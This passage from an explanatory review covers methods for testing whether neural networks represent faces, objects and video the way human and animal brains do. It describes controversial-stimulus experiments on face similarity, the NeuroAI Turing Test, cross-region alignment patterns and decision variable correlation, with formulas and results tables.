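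Ratings can also vary with the form of the question. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that GPT-4o's similarity ratings for named objects correlated at only 0.48 and 0.53 with its ratings for two sets of pictures of the same objects. A matrix built from one kind of question may therefore not describe the model's answers to another kind, let alone its hidden states. Three of the model families that rated the rocks (Gemma, Qwen and Llama) have public weights, so researchers could compare the ratings with hidden states for the same photographs.

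## Experiments that separate models with similar scores

Several models often match the same human data about equally well. Researchers can try to separate them by changing how they compare geometries, as with the curvature-based measure for faces or the core RSM. They can also look for items on which the models disagree, or require a model to match people in more than one respect.

Jozwik, O’Keeffe and colleagues (2022), in *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, asked 26 people to judge how different the faces were in 232 pairs of computer-generated faces, and tested how well 16 models of face perception predicted their judgments. The faces came from the Basel Face Model, a statistical description of how shape and colouring vary across 3D scans of 200 adults. Simple distances between faces within this description predicted the judgments as well as state-of-the-art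 neural networks did, possibly because faces with very different shapes tend to differ in colour and texture too, so a model that measures only one of these properties can predict judgments that depend on another.

### Searching for disagreement

A controversial stimulus is an item for which two or more models make different predictions. In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte proposed using such items to find out which networks recognise images as people do. If two networks give an image different labels, at most one of them can agree with a person's answer. Golan and colleagues contrast controversial stimuli with adversarial examples, which are images designed to fool a network. An adversarial example may fool both networks being compared, and then it can't separate them.

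The method also works for similarity. A researcher writes down the dissimilarity each model predicts for each pair of items, searches for pairs on which the predictions conflict, and asks people to judge those pairs. Suppose model A compares only the shapes of two faces, and model B compares only their colouring:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original faces, pair 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Original faces, pair 2 | 6 | 7 |
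| Altered faces, pair 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Altered faces, pair 2 | 6 | 3 |

Both models predict that people will find pair 2 more dissimilar in the original faces, so the judgment can't distinguish the models. A computer then alters the colouring without changing the shapes. Model A still predicts that pair 2 will seem more dissimilar, but model B now predicts pair 1, so either choice will contradict one of the models.

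With more models, the search needs a score to maximise. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, treat each model in turn as if it were the correct one. They calculate how well its predicted dissimilarities correlate with those of a second copy of the same model, trained from different random weights. They then subtract the correlation with the best rival. If x is this difference, the score is the average over all the models of

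−exp(−10x)

Raising x from −0.1 to 0 improves a model's term by 1.72, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 improves it by only 0.01, so the search concentrates on models that are still easy to confuse. The second copy matters because two networks with the same training can differ by chance, so a search for disagreement alone might select faces that separate two copies of one model as much as they separate different models.

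The computer starts with random faces and repeatedly adjusts the settings of a face generator in the direction that raises the score. Limits on the settings keep the faces realistic.

Golan and colleagues first tried the method on 90 people and six networks. One group judged random faces, another judged pairs chosen to cover the full range of dissimilarity, and a third judged controversial pairs. Judgments of the full-range pairs were very reliable, but every network came close to the noise ceiling. Only the controversial pairs produced a clear winner. The researchers call such stimuli a "magnifying glass" for differences between models and don't treat the scores as an absolute measure of how good a model is.

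### Six networks and 864 people

Some of the same researchers ran a much larger experiment. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, compared six networks that all used the VGG-16 architecture but had learned different tasks:

- One learned inverse rendering, which means working out the shape, texture, expression, pose and lighting that produced a synthetic face.
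- One learned to label the objects in ImageNet photographs.
- Two learned to identify faces, one from photographs of real people and the other from synthetic faces.
- Two were autoencoders that learned to reconstruct faces, again from either photographs or synthetic faces.

The experiment used three families of test images. The first two came from the Basel Face Model, which had also produced the synthetic training faces. In the first family, all the faces looked straight ahead. In the second, the two faces in each pair pointed in directions 45° apart. The third family consisted of photorealistic faces from StyleGAN3, an image-generating network. For each family, the researchers made 12 random and 12 controversial sets of 72 pairs, and a separate group of 12 people judged each set. Simulations of model recovery found the correct network more often with the controversial sets than with the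 random ones. The researchers had chosen the controversial sets from 36 candidates partly for their ability to reveal the correct network.

Participants saw six pairs of faces at a time and arranged them from "same person" to the most dissimilar pair. The researchers computed the squared Euclidean distance between the two faces of each pair in every layer of each network. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the network's order and the participant's. For each participant, they used the layer that best predicted the other participants' judgments. They did not fit the networks to human data.

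To compare the correlations statistically, the researchers converted them to Fisher's z:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

A rise in r from 0.5 to 0.6 is a rise of 0.14 in z. The table shows how far each network's z fell below the noise ceiling, so smaller numbers are better.

| Training task | Frontal, random | Frontal, controversial | Turned, random | Turned, controversial | Photorealistic, random | Photorealistic, controversial | All six |
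|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse rendering | 0.158 | 0.246 | 0.501 | 0.476 | 0.593 | 0.813 | 0.462 |
| Labelling objects | 0.202 | 0.275 | 0.535 | 0.609 | 0.534 | 0.523 | 0.443 |
| Identifying faces, photographs | 0.147 | 0.292 | 0.601 | 0.723 | 0.420 | 0.572 | 0.456 |
| Identifying faces, synthetic | 0.185 | 0.377 | 0.502 | 0.534 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.501 |
| Reconstructing faces, photographs | 0.140 | 0.277 | 0.507 | 0.471 | 0.707 | 0.837 | 0.487 |
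| Reconstructing faces, synthetic | 0.189 | 0.501 | 0.568 | 0.791 | 0.716 | 0.800 | 0.591 |

With random frontal faces, the best and worst networks were only 0.062 apart, and no two differed significantly. With controversial frontal faces, that gap grew to 0.255. The networks that had learned to identify or reconstruct synthetic faces did significantly worse than the other four, which didn't differ significantly from one another. For example, the inverse rendering network scored 0.131 higher than the synthetic identification network, and the network that learned reconstruction from photographs scored 0.224 higher than the one that learned it from synthetic faces.

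Turning the heads separated some of the networks even with random pairs. With controversial pairs, inverse rendering and reconstruction from photographs were nearly tied and beat the other networks by 0.058 to 0.320.

Different models did best on the photorealistic faces. With random pairs, the network trained to identify people in photographs beat all the others by 0.114 to 0.296. With controversial pairs, this network and the object-labelling network beat the other four by 0.154 to 0.314. Inverse rendering, which had done best on controversial frontal faces, came fifth.

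The gap between the best network and the noise ceiling widened from 0.140 to 0.246 for frontal faces and from 0.420 to 0.523 for photorealistic ones, but narrowed from 0.501 to 0.471 for turned faces. Some widening is expected because the search moves away from pairs on which all the networks agree, including those they all get right. The wider gap shows that even the best network fails on some pairs, but it doesn't measure how well the network predicts judgments of ordinary faces.

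The size of the gaps also depends on using Fisher's z with only six pairs per trial. A perfect order would have an infinite z, so the researchers capped the correlation just below 1, which gives a z of 7.25. Swapping two neighbouring pairs in that order lowers z to 1.76. The averages therefore depend heavily on how often a network gets the order exactly right.

### What the face experiment says about training

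Across all six conditions, the networks trained on inverse rendering, object labelling and identification from photographs did significantly better than the other three, with no significant differences among them. Guo and colleagues point out that all three tasks reward a network for representing stable properties of a face or object and discounting changes in viewpoint and lighting. They conclude that human face perception may be optimised both to infer the causes of a face's appearance and to extract features that distinguish one face from another. An autoencoder has to reproduce every pixel, so it may devote more of its representation to details that matter less to people.

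The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive. Inverse rendering scored only 0.025 higher overall than reconstruction from photographs, and it did best on faces from the generator it had learned to invert. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that similarity between the training and test images may explain some of the results. They also trained only one kind of network on each task, so other details of the training could be responsible.

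The case for training on photographs is stronger, since it usually gave better results than training on synthetic faces, even when the test faces were synthetic. An exception was identifying turned faces, where the network trained on synthetic faces was ahead by 0.189 on controversial pairs.

No single layer matched people throughout. Middle layers did best with frontal faces, and late layers with photorealistic ones in the two leading networks. Guo and colleagues suggest that people's judgments may draw on several levels of processing. The background may also have contributed to the mismatch for photorealistic faces, since the researchers told people to ignore it but it could still affect the networks' distances.

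This kind of experiment mainly checks the second inference, from matching geometry to shared features. Networks that match people's judgments of ordinary faces by using different features make different predictions about controversial ones, much as the colour and shape detectors did when a red square appeared. But the search can only separate the networks a researcher includes, using differences that the face generator can produce. A network outside the comparison might match people's judgments equally well using other features. The experiment also measures human geometry only through judgments, so it can't show whether the best-matching network arranges faces as the brain does.

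### The variation between individuals

To test internal representations directly, researchers need to know how close a match to expect. Feather and colleagues propose using the differences between individuals as the standard. They call this the NeuroAI Turing Test, after the field that uses artificial networks to model the brain and Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's behaviour can pass for a person's. To pass the complete test, a model must be as close to individual people or animals as they are to one another, in both behaviour and internal representations.

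For a chosen measure of distance M, researchers calculate two sets of numbers:

- M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of individuals i and j;
- M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for the model m and every individual i.

X stands for the responses of a person, animal or model to the same items. Researchers first correct the distances for measurement noise. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and if the model's distances are not systematically larger.

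The test measures behaviour and representations separately, so researchers do not have to infer matching geometry from matching choices. A model could pass one part and fail the other. Researchers who study a single brain region can use the representational part alone.

A pass is less informative when the data are limited or noisy. With three people, each set of distances has only three values. Even if every model distance were larger than every distance between people, a two-sided rank test would give p = 0.10, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The requirement that the distances not be systematically larger would catch this extreme case, but subtler differences could go undetected. Feather and colleagues call this a limitation of the data and recommend checking whether individuals become more alike as researchers record more neurons or show more items. If they do, the existing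 data underestimate how closely a model should match.

A model can also match individuals better than those individuals match one another. Feather and colleagues suggest this may happen when a model resembles an average brain and lacks any one brain's quirks.

Models are already close to this limit on some standard data sets. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the agreement between animals in predicting responses in monkey IT and mouse visual cortex. Models remain far below that agreement in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates. The researchers see the high scores as a reason to collect more demanding data. They don't think any model yet passes for a whole brain, because models' behaviour still differs clearly from people's.

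The result depends on the measure, which researchers choose to suit their question. Under RSA, two systems that detect different properties could pass the test if their distances match, so the test can't establish the second inference by itself.

Malhotra and Bowers argued that image backgrounds account for much of the networks' success in predicting monkey IT. Feather and colleagues use the comparison between individuals to answer this objection, replying that IT itself responds to more than an object's category, so a good model should reproduce its responses to backgrounds as well. This is a fair defence of including backgrounds in the score, but the overall score still doesn't show whether a network represents the objects correctly.

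### Patterns across brain regions

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) extended the NeuroAI Turing Test by comparing a model with several brain regions at once. They compared 47 vision networks with fMRI recordings of 19 visual regions in ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos.

They first scored the networks on each region separately. They counted a network as equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best one's 95% confidence interval. Most regions had several equivalent networks, although these differed in design and training.

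The two measures also produced different results on the NeuroAI Turing Test. Under linear regression, the best networks matched people at least as well as people matched one another in almost every region. Under RSA, a version of V-JEPA 2, a network that learns from videos by predicting missing parts, scored highest overall, but it reached between 30% and 86% of the agreement between two people, depending on the region.

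To separate the equivalent networks, Höfling and colleagues used what they call an alignment pattern. They compare one region in one person with all 19 regions in another person and list the scores. They make the same list for a network layer, then calculate the Pearson correlation between the two lists. In an invented example, two networks match V1, the first visual area of the cortex, equally well:

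| | Match with V1 | Match with V4 | Match with MT | Correlation with V1's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 in another person | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | – |
| Network A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Network B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.87 |

V4 is a later visual area, and MT responds strongly to motion. Network A resembles the other regions in the same proportions as V1 does. Network B resembles MT more than it resembles V1, so it is a poor model of V1 in particular. The correlation does not depend on the overall level of the scores, so A gets a perfect result although its match with V1 is only half as close as another person's. Höfling and colleagues therefore require a network to do well on both the ordinary score and the pattern.

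The human patterns were consistent from person to person and differed between regions. The researchers compared them with maps of the physical connections between regions, averaged over 1,065 people. The patterns agreed with the maps more than expected by chance in six of the 19 regions, including V1, V2 and V3. This gives the patterns some independent support, mostly in early visual areas.

No network's pattern was as similar to the human patterns as those were to each other. The network with the highest ordinary score often didn't have the most humanlike pattern. Requiring both a high score and a humanlike pattern left far fewer candidates for most regions and ruled out the V-JEPA networks for most of them.

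These results count against the second inference. If a network matches a region's geometry but has the wrong relations to other regions, it probably doesn't perform that region's role. Höfling and colleagues distinguish a useful tool for predicting brain activity, which may need only a high ordinary score, from a model of how the brain computes. Matching the pattern doesn't show that a network computes as the brain does, because the pattern is a list of similarity scores that different features could also produce. The remaining networks were also only equivalent to the best available network, which still matched the brain less well than another brain did.

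### The part of a representation that separates two categories

Qian and colleagues used decision variable correlation to get the result described earlier, that more accurate networks matched monkeys less well. An image's decision variable is its position along the direction that best separates two categories.

Finding this direction is difficult when a network has thousands of units and there are only 400 images per category, because many directions separate the images about equally well. The researchers therefore reduced each system's activity to its first 25 principal components. To correct for noise, they randomly divided the neurons or units of each system into two halves and calculated

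corrected correlation = correlation between systems / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The reliability of a system is the correlation between the decision variables from its two halves. The correlation between systems A and B is the geometric mean of the four correlations between a half of A and a half of B. If that correlation is 0.3 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.72, the corrected value is 0.5.

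Networks trained on larger data sets correlated with the monkeys at 0.24 on average, compared with 0.29 for ordinary ImageNet networks. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples averaged 0.27 with the monkeys but 0.69 with one another. Networks that converge with one another are therefore not necessarily converging on the brain's solution.

The negative correlation with ImageNet accuracy also appeared in a second data set (−0.84), though only one monkey in it had enough recorded neurons. RSA on category averages showed a similar decline in the main data set, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the new measure. In a simulation, however, task-irrelevant fluctuations shared by two systems strongly affected RSA scores but barely changed decision variable correlation.

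The method also avoids a problem with comparing errors directly. Cohen's kappa measures how often two systems are right or wrong on the same items, corrected for chance. If their accuracies differ by d, kappa can be no higher than

(1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

With a difference of 30 percentage points, the maximum is 0.45, however similar the systems are in other ways. Qian and colleagues argue that such differences partly explain why earlier studies found very low agreement between people and networks.

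Decision variable correlation checks a version of the first inference, because two systems can categorize images equally well and still arrange them differently along the direction that separates the categories. It doesn't measure the rest of the geometry. It also assumes an ideal linear readout, which may not be the one the brain uses, and the monkeys viewed the images without classifying them.

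Two systems' decision variables can correlate even if the systems recognise objects in different ways. When Qian and colleagues applied the method to the images' raw pixels, the resulting decision variables correlated with those of the two monkeys at 0.15 and 0.20. Some of the networks' average correlation of 0.29 may therefore come from simple differences between the pictures, such as the outlines of cars and chairs, that are available without further visual processing.
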